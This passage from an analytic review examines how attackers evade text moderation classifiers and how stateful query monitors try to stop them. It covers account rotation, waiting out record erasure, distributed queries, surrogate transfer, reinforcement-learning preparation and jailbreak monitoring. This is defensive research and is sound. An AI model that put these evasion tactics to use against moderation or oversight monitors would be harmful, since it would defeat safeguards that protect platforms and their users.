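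This detector needs 51 queries before it can react, which is few for an attack on images but many for one on text. The LBA attack usually got a short film review past the classifier within 50 queries, so the search could end before the detector reacted. TextFooler's 733 queries for a long review would lead to 14 bans. On a platform, strikes would probably stop the attacker sooner. On an API, the bans would add the cost of replacement accounts, which would be small if accounts are cheap.

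The detector could flag an attack earlier by comparing each query with fewer neighbours. But it would then need a stricter similarity threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%, which would make it easier for an attacker to avoid detection.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. Each list of 256 numbers takes 512 bytes. If a customer sent Google's image service the maximum of 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours, the lists would take up 5.5 GB. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated that storing them would cost the provider at most $0.14 a month.

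### Comparing queries across accounts

An attacker who switches accounts starts with an empty record each time. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with earlier ones from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes disappear, then moves a window along the row of pixels and turns the contents at each position into a code called a hash. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint. If more than 25 match the fingerprint of any earlier picture, it flags the query. The hashes depend on a secret random value, so an outsider can't calculate them.

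In tests of five attacks on four image collections, Blacklight detected every run before the attack succeeded. It detected four of the attacks after an average of 2 to 7 queries and the fifth after an average of 19 to 48. Its false alarm rate was below 0.1%.

Li, Shan and colleagues also compared Blacklight with the 2019 detector on small photographs. The service rejected flagged queries, but the attacker kept sending more. The older detector flagged less than 2% of each attack's queries, and between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded. Blacklight flagged between 69% and nearly 100% of the queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts.

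Rejecting queries also harms honest users less than banning accounts does, because a false alarm denies them one answer instead of closing their account. But a forum that gets no verdict from its moderation provider must still publish the comment unchecked, block it or ask a moderator to read it.

These attacks usually needed hundreds or thousands of queries, far more than many searches on text need. To simulate more efficient attacks, the researchers kept only a sample of each attack's queries. With samples of 50 queries, Blacklight detected between 89% and 100% of the attacks. With samples of 10, it detected between 31% and 100%, depending on the attack.

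A fingerprint takes up to 1,600 bytes, about three times as much as a list of 256 numbers. For a service with 500 million requests a day, as Perspective API had in 2021, storing one per request would take up to 800 GB a day. The defender can limit storage by erasing the record every day or two, but patient attackers can then wait for each erasure and continue. With daily erasure, the fastest attack that waited after each rejection took 1,092 days. At the same pace, a 50-query search on text would take only about seven weeks.

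### Harmless near-copies

Some honest users also send long runs of nearly identical queries, such as pictures from a security camera. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by assessing a query's history instead of its closest match.

Their detector links each query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. In the forum example, comments 2, 3 and 5 would all link to comment 1, while comment 4 would stay unlinked. The detector adds up the similarities in each linked group and uses a statistical test to pick out groups with unusually high totals. A neural network then analyses the shape of these groups. An attack tends to produce a dense cluster around one picture, then move to a new picture and produce another cluster there. Harmless copies form looser, scattered clusters.

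Averaged over six attacks and four image collections, Li, Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of harmless ones. It needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with about five for Blacklight, but waiting for more queries greatly reduced false alarms on near-identical images. When the team submitted the frames of 100 face videos as queries, their detector wrongly flagged 0.23% of them and Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68%.

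An attack that adapts to detection succeeded 78% of the time against the Blacklight detector but only 4% of the time against query provenance analysis.

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.04% can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In the main tests, where 1% of queries belonged to attacks, 98% of the detector's alarms were correct. If only one query in 100,000 belonged to an attack, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 42 false alarms for every correct alarm.

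*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) also uses the classifier's scores, which every provider has, even one that shows customers only verdicts. The detector collects at least 15 similar queries, then examines their scores in order of arrival. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier results, so the scores tend to follow a trend, while the scores for camera pictures go up and down without one. The Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, measures whether scores are related to the ones before them.

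The table shows how many of 100 sequences each detector flagged. Each sequence contained 50 pictures at the size used in ImageNet.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, standard settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Similarity and scores over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Camera pictures | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |

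Tuning Blacklight removed all its false alarms but made it miss more than half of the attacks. Adding the scores avoided both problems in this test. In a harder test that mixed attack queries into a stream of other pictures, Lee and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate of 6% for their detector on ImageNet, compared with 42% for Blacklight with its standard settings. These rates are shares of the flagged queries, so they aren't comparable with the 0.04% for query provenance analysis, which is a share of the harmless queries.

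The detector used at most about 25 MB of memory for streams of roughly 30,000 queries. It took an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on small images and 45 on larger ones. If detection on text were equally slow, many of the shortest searches would be over or nearly over by the time the detector identified them.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

Every detector needs a threshold for how close two queries must be to count as near-copies. A looser threshold catches more searches but also more ordinary users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved an upper limit on what such a detector can achieve:

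highest possible detection rate = P(size of the attacker's change ≤ K × M / (1 − f))

P is probability, and *f* is the chance that the detector mistakes two ordinary queries for near-copies. *M* is the average distance between two ordinary queries. *K* measures how much the detector's numbers or codes distort distances, and a value of 1 means they keep all distances in proportion.

The proof is that if the threshold were looser than the formula allows, so many pairs of ordinary queries would fall within it that the false-alarm rate would exceed *f*. The detector must therefore miss every change larger than K × M / (1 − f). If M is 10, K is 1 and f is 0.1%, the detector can catch changes of up to 10.01, so if half of the attacker's changes are larger, it catches at most half of them. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% would raise the limit to 12.5.

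With these figures, the limit matters only if the attacker's queries differ from each other about as much as ordinary ones do. A search that changes one word at a time usually stays far below it. The formula gives only the best possible result, and a real detector may do much worse.

In the proof, f is the false-alarm rate for a single pair of queries, but a service compares each new query with every query in its record. If f is one in a million and the record holds a million queries, an ordinary query has about a 63% chance of matching at least one of them, assuming the matches are independent. Requiring several matches, as the 2019 detector does, makes false alarms less likely.

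The proof also assumes that the attacker adds random noise that follows a bell curve, which is realistic for pixels but not for words. It requires the detector's numbers to preserve distances within fixed bounds, and Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that Blacklight's hashes don't strictly meet this condition. In their experiments on two large image collections, detection and false alarms still rose together, as predicted.

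In the same experiments, queries that were further apart were harder to detect but gave the attacker a worse estimate of which direction to move in, so the search was less effective. It is unclear whether this also holds for text, where an attacker who sees only verdicts can sometimes learn more by changing several words at once.

### What changes with text

Ordinary texts are often much closer together than ordinary photographs. Readers quote the same line from a novel, campaigners post an organisation's template, and people repost their unanswered comments. All of these reduce *M* in the formula, so the detector must use a stricter threshold or accept more false alarms.

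Programmers used fingerprints to find plagiarism and spam long before Blacklight applied them to images, but fingerprints work less well on short texts because a small change affects a larger share of the text. If a detector makes one hash from every three neighbouring words, "Finished it yesterday and the gardener did it" produces six hashes. Replacing "gardener" changes three of them, and the three that still match are too few because Blacklight requires more than half. In a 215-word review, replacing one word changes at most three of 213 hashes.

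Counting shared words can also mislead a detector. "The gardener did it" and "The gardener never did it" are almost identical but have opposite meanings, while "It all comes back to the gardener" shares fewer words with the first sentence but gives away the same ending. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that a detector for text must therefore judge similarity by meaning, usually with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. This can also cause false alarms. If 40 readers independently guess that the gardener did it, their comments will have similar embeddings even though nobody is running a search.

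Edits to rejected posts are the hardest case. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls near-duplicates of previously denied requests a strong sign that someone is repeatedly trying to get past a language model's safeguards. But an honest commenter who removes an insult after a warning also submits a near-duplicate of a rejected text, and older versions of Coral's comment software invited people to do this. Scores over time may not distinguish attackers from honest commenters, because both respond to each verdict and lower the score.

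The number of attempts is probably a better guide, since few people would edit the same comment 50 times. A forum can count each member's attempts, but the provider of a hosted moderation service may see only the forum's account. If 50 members post the same campaign message with small changes, the provider receives 50 near-copies from one customer. Penalising customers for sending near-copies could therefore harm ordinary forums, unless they tell the provider which comments come from the same person.

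Few researchers have tested stateful detection on text classifiers. One exception, *Proactive detection of query based adversarial scenarios in NLP systems*, proposes Stateful Query Analysis to find suspiciously similar sequences of queries before they produce an evasive text. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested detection on images and left text to future work, as did Li, Shan and colleagues. Their detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a moderation service would catch a search or interfere with an honest user.

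### Text monitoring across many accounts

Most recent work on monitoring text concerns the misuse of chatbots and AI agents, not moderation classifiers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a defence that keeps each user's past queries and responses and blocks the user once there is enough evidence of misuse, but notes that attackers may rotate accounts to evade it. *MalProtect* (2023), a detector for attacks on malware classifiers, avoids this weakness by pooling queries from all users. When its record is full, it drops only the oldest queries, so an attacker can't wait for a complete reset.

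Comparing pooled requests takes more computation. Regrouping a million stored texts from scratch for every new one would require comparing about 500 billion pairs. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) instead compares a new request with the average of each existing group. The request joins the nearest group if it is close enough and otherwise starts a new one. A second monitor then checks whether the related requests together form an attack. The system adds little delay for most users, but the slowest 1% of requests take noticeably longer.

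Reading a group of similar queries together also helps to distinguish honest near-copies from an attack, because 50 birthday messages may be similar without being suspicious. It helps less with rejected comments, since an honest user's edit and an attacker's rewording can look alike even to a careful reader. When Sabolić and colleagues tested monitoring based on such groups, it cut the success rates of two unmodified iterative attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but attacks adapted to the monitoring got through.

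Spreading a search across accounts makes it harder to detect, even when the provider pools all queries. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studied this using real chatbot conversations and attackers trying to copy a model. Each attacking account sent no more queries than a typical user, so a monitor had to rely on the combined pattern of queries. The 50 attacking accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, but would be only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. A monitor that finds them in the test could therefore miss them on a large service, or find them only by also flagging many ordinary users.

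## Evasion that needs few queries

Rate limits, strikes and monitoring for near-copies affect only the queries that reach a service. An attacker who searches for evasions elsewhere, or who already knows what the classifier misses, sends very few queries.

### Searching on a surrogate

With a surrogate classifier, an attacker can run the whole search on their own machine and submit only the finished text.

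The transfer rate, *t*, is the share of texts evading the surrogate that also evade the real classifier. If each text has the same independent chance of doing so, the attacker has to submit 1/*t* finished texts on average for each one that gets through.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, measured the rate for four surrogates. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on either Wikipedia comments or ToxiGen, and reworded texts until the surrogate misjudged them. They then gave the reworded texts to Llama Guard 2, a larger, publicly downloadable moderation model from Meta.

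| Surrogate | Transfer rate, all texts | Transfer rate, toxic texts only |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia comments | 3.1% | 26% |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia comments | 1.8% | 19% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 14.6% | 42% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 8.3% | 31% |

The last column matters most for evasion, because the overall rates include harmless texts that Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged after the rewording. With the ToxiGen surrogates, an attacker would need about two or three finished texts per success. Attacking Llama Guard 2 directly, with access to its parameters, worked on 80% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts, so attacks using a surrogate were much less successful but still often worked.

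The rates for Wikipedia comments are low mainly because Llama Guard 2 has no rule against ordinary rudeness. It caught only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before any rewording, so most of them didn't need to be reworded. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that transfer depends more on the texts and rules than on the type of model.

Tests on images gave much lower transfer rates. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), altered images fooled the image-moderation model they were made for in 76% to 86% of cases, but other models in 0.7% to 3.7%. The paper attributes the drop to differences in the models' encoders, the parts that turn an image into numbers. The attack made models flag safe images, so it is only indirect evidence about evasion. It also relied on tiny pixel changes fitted to one encoder, whereas replacing a word changes the input to every text classifier.

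*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts developed against a small chat model got past four moderation classifiers, two of them OpenAI's, about 82% of the time. Some of those prompts might have passed without any search, so the figure may overstate how much the search contributed.

The results for Llama Guard 2 show that evasive texts can transfer between models, so the claim in *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) that they work only on the model they were made for is too strong. Even a transfer rate of 3.7% would mean about 27 posts per success, which fits within one day's cap on X. Around 26 of those posts would be flagged, enough to use up three accounts and most of a fourth at seven violations each. The LBA attack took about 83 queries for each usable short review, but the tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. An attacker who needs one particular text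 to pass may also find that every version of it fails.

The attacker also has to choose a surrogate without knowing its transfer rate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found, in tests with 68 image classifiers, that a surrogate's own resistance to attack did not predict how well attacks transferred.

A platform can lower the transfer rate by training on its own data and writing rules that differ from those of public models. A forum that runs a downloadable model unchanged lacks this protection, because an attacker can download the same model. If the settings match, nearly everything that passes the attacker's copy will also pass the forum's.

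### Learning a classifier's weaknesses in advance

An attacker can also reduce the number of queries needed for each text by making many beforehand. Przybyła and colleagues built XARELLO to imitate an experienced organisation, such as Russia's Internet Research Agency, that has learned over the years what a platform lets through. Unlike most searches, which start afresh with every text, XARELLO learns from which replacements worked on earlier texts.

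The program is trained by reinforcement learning. It replaces a word and submits the text. If the verdict changes, it receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, the reward is the amount by which the score moved in the right direction. A neural network learns from these results to predict the reward for every possible replacement, so that in a real attack the program can try the most promising one first.

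The table compares XARELLO with BERT-ATTACK, using BERT as the target and the four tasks from the BODEGA benchmark.

| Texts | BERT-ATTACK: queries (success) | XARELLO before learning | XARELLO after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 80 (70%) | 90 (77%) | 30 (96%) |
| Fact-checking texts | 147 (77%) | 74 (86%) | 7 (99.5%) |
| Twitter threads | 774 (44%) | 764 (33%) | 632 (44%) |
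| News articles | 648 (96%) | 600 (56%) | 564 (58%) |

Learning cut the number of queries XARELLO used on a fact-checking text by 90%, but on a news article by only 6%. During the learning phase, it could make at most five replacements before starting again, which is rarely enough to change the verdict on a long text, so it had few successes to learn from. On news articles, XARELLO used about 970 queries per success and BERT-ATTACK about 670, so XARELLO would never make up for the queries it used while learning.

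Przybyła and colleagues argue that a platform is more likely to tolerate 5 similar messages in a row than 133, which are the average query counts for fact-checking texts against the weakest classifier. The average of 5 does not include the queries used in training. For fact-checking, the program went through 3,200 training texts 20 times, using 5 to 25 queries per text each time, for a total of 320,000 to 1.6 million queries. Checking progress on another 400 texts after each round raises the total to between 360,000 and 1.8 million.

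After preparation, XARELLO needs about 139 fewer queries per text than BERT-ATTACK when attacking BERT. The attacker has to reword between 2,600 and 12,900 texts before this reduction makes up for the queries used in preparation.

*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which presents a different attack on misinformation detectors, rejects reinforcement learning as impractical because commercial APIs limit rates and charge per query. This objection holds for platforms, where 360,000 posts at 50 a day would take almost 20 years, and which don't show the scores the method needs. It is much weaker for hosted services. At 600 requests per minute, the preparation takes between 10 and 50 hours. Hartmann and colleagues list a 2024 price of $0.40 per 1,000 calls for Microsoft's service, so the preparation would cost $144 to $720, which an organisation with staff could easily afford.

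Frequent updates are a better protection than the price. If the preparation takes *A* queries, each text then takes *q*, and the attacker rewords *N* texts before the classifier changes, the average is

queries per text = A / N + q

With the smallest preparation for fact-checking, attacking 10,000 texts takes an average of 43 queries per text, including the preparation. If an update arrives after 1,000 texts, the average is 367, more than twice what BERT-ATTACK needs without any preparation. An update can also arrive during the preparation, which takes 4 to 21 days at one query per second. If updates come at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance of finishing before an update is 87% for the shortest preparation and 50% for the longest.

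An update may not remove every weakness, so an attacker might be able to adjust the old program instead of starting again. Przybyła and colleagues mention the frequency of updates as a practical limit but do not test the effect of an update. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes a similar argument about software that detects network intrusions, saying that it is hardest to evade when the model keeps changing. OpenAI lets customers stay on a fixed version, which keeps an attacker's old program useful.

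The texts XARELLO produces also vary in quality. Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 of its propaganda sentences and found that it often replaced parts of words, which produced some non-words and ungrammatical sentences. Readers may overlook a slight misspelling, but a post full of them is less persuasive.

### Using one result many times

An attacker can also spread the cost of a search by using its result again. If it takes 400 queries to find a pattern of rewording and the attacker uses it in 1,000 posts, the search costs 0.4 queries per post. The saving lasts until the platform notices the pattern and starts to catch it. With *Q* queries for the search, *v* posts a day and *T* days until the platform reacts,

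search queries per post = Q / (v × T)

The table assumes a 400-query search and 100 posts a day across several accounts.

| Time until the platform reacts | Posts that use the pattern | Search queries per post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 4 | 96 |
| 1 day | 100 | 4 |
| 10 days | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| 100 days | 10,000 | 0.04 |

If the platform cuts its posting cap from 200 a day to 50, the search on one account takes eight days instead of two. It still takes 400 queries, so the figures in the table stay the same. The lower cap also slows reuse on each account, but the attacker can make up for that with more accounts, which don't collect strikes as long as their posts pass. If the platform reacts in one day instead of ten, every post becomes ten times as expensive.

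Phishing, in which criminals imitate a real website to steal passwords, shows how a fast response limits the reuse of an attack. Apruzzese (2022) notes that a phishing site becomes useless once someone adds it to a blocklist, which happens quickly. Phishers carry on anyway, so a site's short useful life makes each attempt more expensive but does not end phishing.

A moderation service may need new training data to recognise an evasion pattern in texts it has never seen, which is harder than matching identical copies against a blocklist. Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters caught nearly all the messages with added "good words", but only after someone had collected examples of the attack.

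Some known weaknesses last for years. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) retested one that other researchers had published long before, in which Perspective API gave negated insults high toxicity scores, and found no significant improvement. This error doesn't help evaders, because it flags harmless comments, but it shows that publishing a weakness does not guarantee a quick fix. According to Kahu and Ahuja, Perspective did begin flagging the altered texts from a 2017 attack, so its response time varied greatly between weaknesses.

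A platform that discovers a pattern late can still search older posts for it and remove the matches. This makes each post less valuable to the attacker, though it can't reverse the effect on people who have already read it.

### Texts that pass without a search

The member of the crime forum could have skipped the search by hinting at the ending, because classifiers often miss a meaning that a text only implies. The best evidence comes from an audit that Hartmann and colleagues ran in 2024. The table gives the share of hateful texts in four collections that each commercial service missed. ToxiGen and SBIC contain mostly implicit hate, while the other two contain explicit hate.

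| Service | ToxiGen (implicit, mostly machine-written) | SBIC (implicit, written by people) | Civil Comments (explicit, long) | HateXplain (explicit, short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 53% | 26% | 9% |
| Amazon | 52% | 25% | 8% | 20% |
| Google | 36% | 22% | 2% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 42% | 28% | 10% |
| Perspective | 75% | 55% | 21% | 21% |

If a service misses 22% of such texts, a person must write 4.5 on average for one to pass. If it misses 75%, the average is 1.3. No rate limit that ordinary users would tolerate could prevent so few attempts.

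Google's service had low miss rates but many false alarms. It flagged between 39% and 77% of the harmless texts, depending on the collection. The false alarms included replies that argue against hate.

Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of 1,086 misses to find out why the services had failed. Depending on the service, 19% to 28% of the misses contained implicit hate, 8% to 15% used unfamiliar names for the targeted group, and only 0% to 3% used spelling variants. In 7% to 12% of cases, the researchers did not consider the text hateful, despite the collection's label, so the true miss rates are probably a little lower than those in the table.

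Spelling variants account for a small share of the missed hateful texts, but this does not prove that services handle them well, because the collections may contain few of them. Many of the tweets that Kahu and Ahuja deliberately altered got past an older version of Perspective. The audit shows that most hateful texts that get past the services have not been altered in this way.

New kinds of text can also evade a classifier because its training data contained nothing like them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public models that screen messages to chatbots. The most accurate model classified 91.0% of the prompts from public test collections correctly but only 33.8% of new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had been in the models' training data. The new prompts may also have been harder,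 so novelty might not explain the whole gap. Messages to chatbots also differ from the posts that moderation services screen. But if novelty accounts for even half of the drop, a writer who can invent new kinds of text has little reason to run a search that takes many queries.

Yang and colleagues needed only three queries per text to get past moderation systems because they exploited the fact that people see a post as it appears on the screen, while a language model receives tokens that leave out much of its appearance. They kept only the changes in appearance that volunteers had found readable and that a given platform could display.

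The tests with volunteers take time and money but no queries, so a rate limit can't make them more expensive. A platform can instead restrict the formatting that posts may use, or have a model examine an image of each post as readers would see it. Examining images takes more computing for every post, including harmless ones.

### What real attackers do

Because some evasion methods need few queries, it is unclear whether anyone outside research runs long automated searches. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics. Many attacks in research papers depend on gradients, which measure how much each small change to the input would change a model's output. The team included people from Meta and the security companies Norton and Robust Intelligence, and presented three case studies.

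The first concerned a commercial detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector could not classify about 9,000 pages with confidence and left them to human experts. Apruzzese and colleagues examined these pages and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Some of the rest used tricks that have been known for decades. The team found no evidence that anyone had used gradients, either there or in a public database of AI incidents.

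The second was Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The early layers, many of which need no machine learning, block attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many queries. Only a few events reach the deep learning model at the end. The system also combines results from several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which action led to which result. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, little malicious activity gets past all four layers, and getting past them takes great effort.

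In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their own expertise instead of an automated attack. The winners saved 288 queries by taking longer, which few criminals would consider worthwhile.

Research rarely measures the money or human effort an attack requires. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

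Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. They concluded that research on evasion often assumes more queries than an outsider could make in practice, but warned that systems remain vulnerable because some attacks need few queries. The survey covered the access that people who build AI systems allow, across many industries, so it provides little evidence of what attackers on social networks do.

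Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies shouldn't pay for models that resist such attacks, because these models make more ordinary mistakes. If all mistakes cost the same and the resistant model stops every attack that the normal one lets through, it is worth having only when

loss of accuracy < accuracy of the normal model × share of inputs that are attacks

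Whether an attack-resistant model is worth using depends on how common attacks are, which nobody has measured for moderation. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the resistant version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, it must stay within a hundredth of a percentage point of the original's accuracy. In their 2023 preprint, Raff and colleagues also point out that academics with no malicious aim carried out some well-known "real-world" attacks.

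### Two explanations for the missing searches

The evidence fits two explanations. Limits may have made automated search impractical, so attackers fall back on simple tactics. Or simple tactics may work so well that attackers never wanted to search, in which case the limits have prevented few searches.

Facebook's early layers support the first explanation, since Meta built them to stop attacks at scale and reports that they do. The phishing pages and the audit of moderation services support the second, because old tricks and plain hints often succeed. The contest fits neither explanation well. Its experts avoided automated attacks, even though their task was to evade a detector, but still needed hundreds of queries.

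The lack of evidence that attackers compute gradients is also less conclusive than it looks. TextFooler, LBA and most other query-based searches don't compute gradients of the target model, so attackers could be using them even if the paper's title is true. The phishing study examined pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove what attackers don't do. Later papers such as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeat their finding without adding new observations.

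The logs of hosted moderation services could help to separate the two explanations, because a search on these services is fast, often free and brings no strikes. If limits are what deters attackers on platforms, long runs of near-copies should be common in these logs. If such runs are rare, attackers probably have little interest in searching. Surrogates complicate this test, because a search on a private machine leaves no log.

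X's cut in its posting cap from 2,400 posts a day to 50 offers another test. If the old cap allowed searches that the new one prevents, X should have seen fewer runs of similar flagged posts after the cut, and fewer evasive posts that take many attempts to find. A comparison with other platforms could rule out a general decline.

The scores of posts that stayed up would also help show whether evaders had searched for a version that passes. A search usually stops at the first such version, so its results should cluster just below the threshold. Texts that pass because the classifier misses their meaning should have scores spread over a much wider range. A platform could randomly sample all published posts, have people pick out the violations and check whether their scores cluster just below the threshold. Honest users who soften a comment after a warning would also produce this cluster, so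 the platform would need to check how many attempts came before each post.

It would be most useful to observe what attackers do when a simple tactic stops working. If they switch to another simple tactic, query limits are not constraining them, but if they start sending long runs of small variations, the limits will matter more as classifiers improve.
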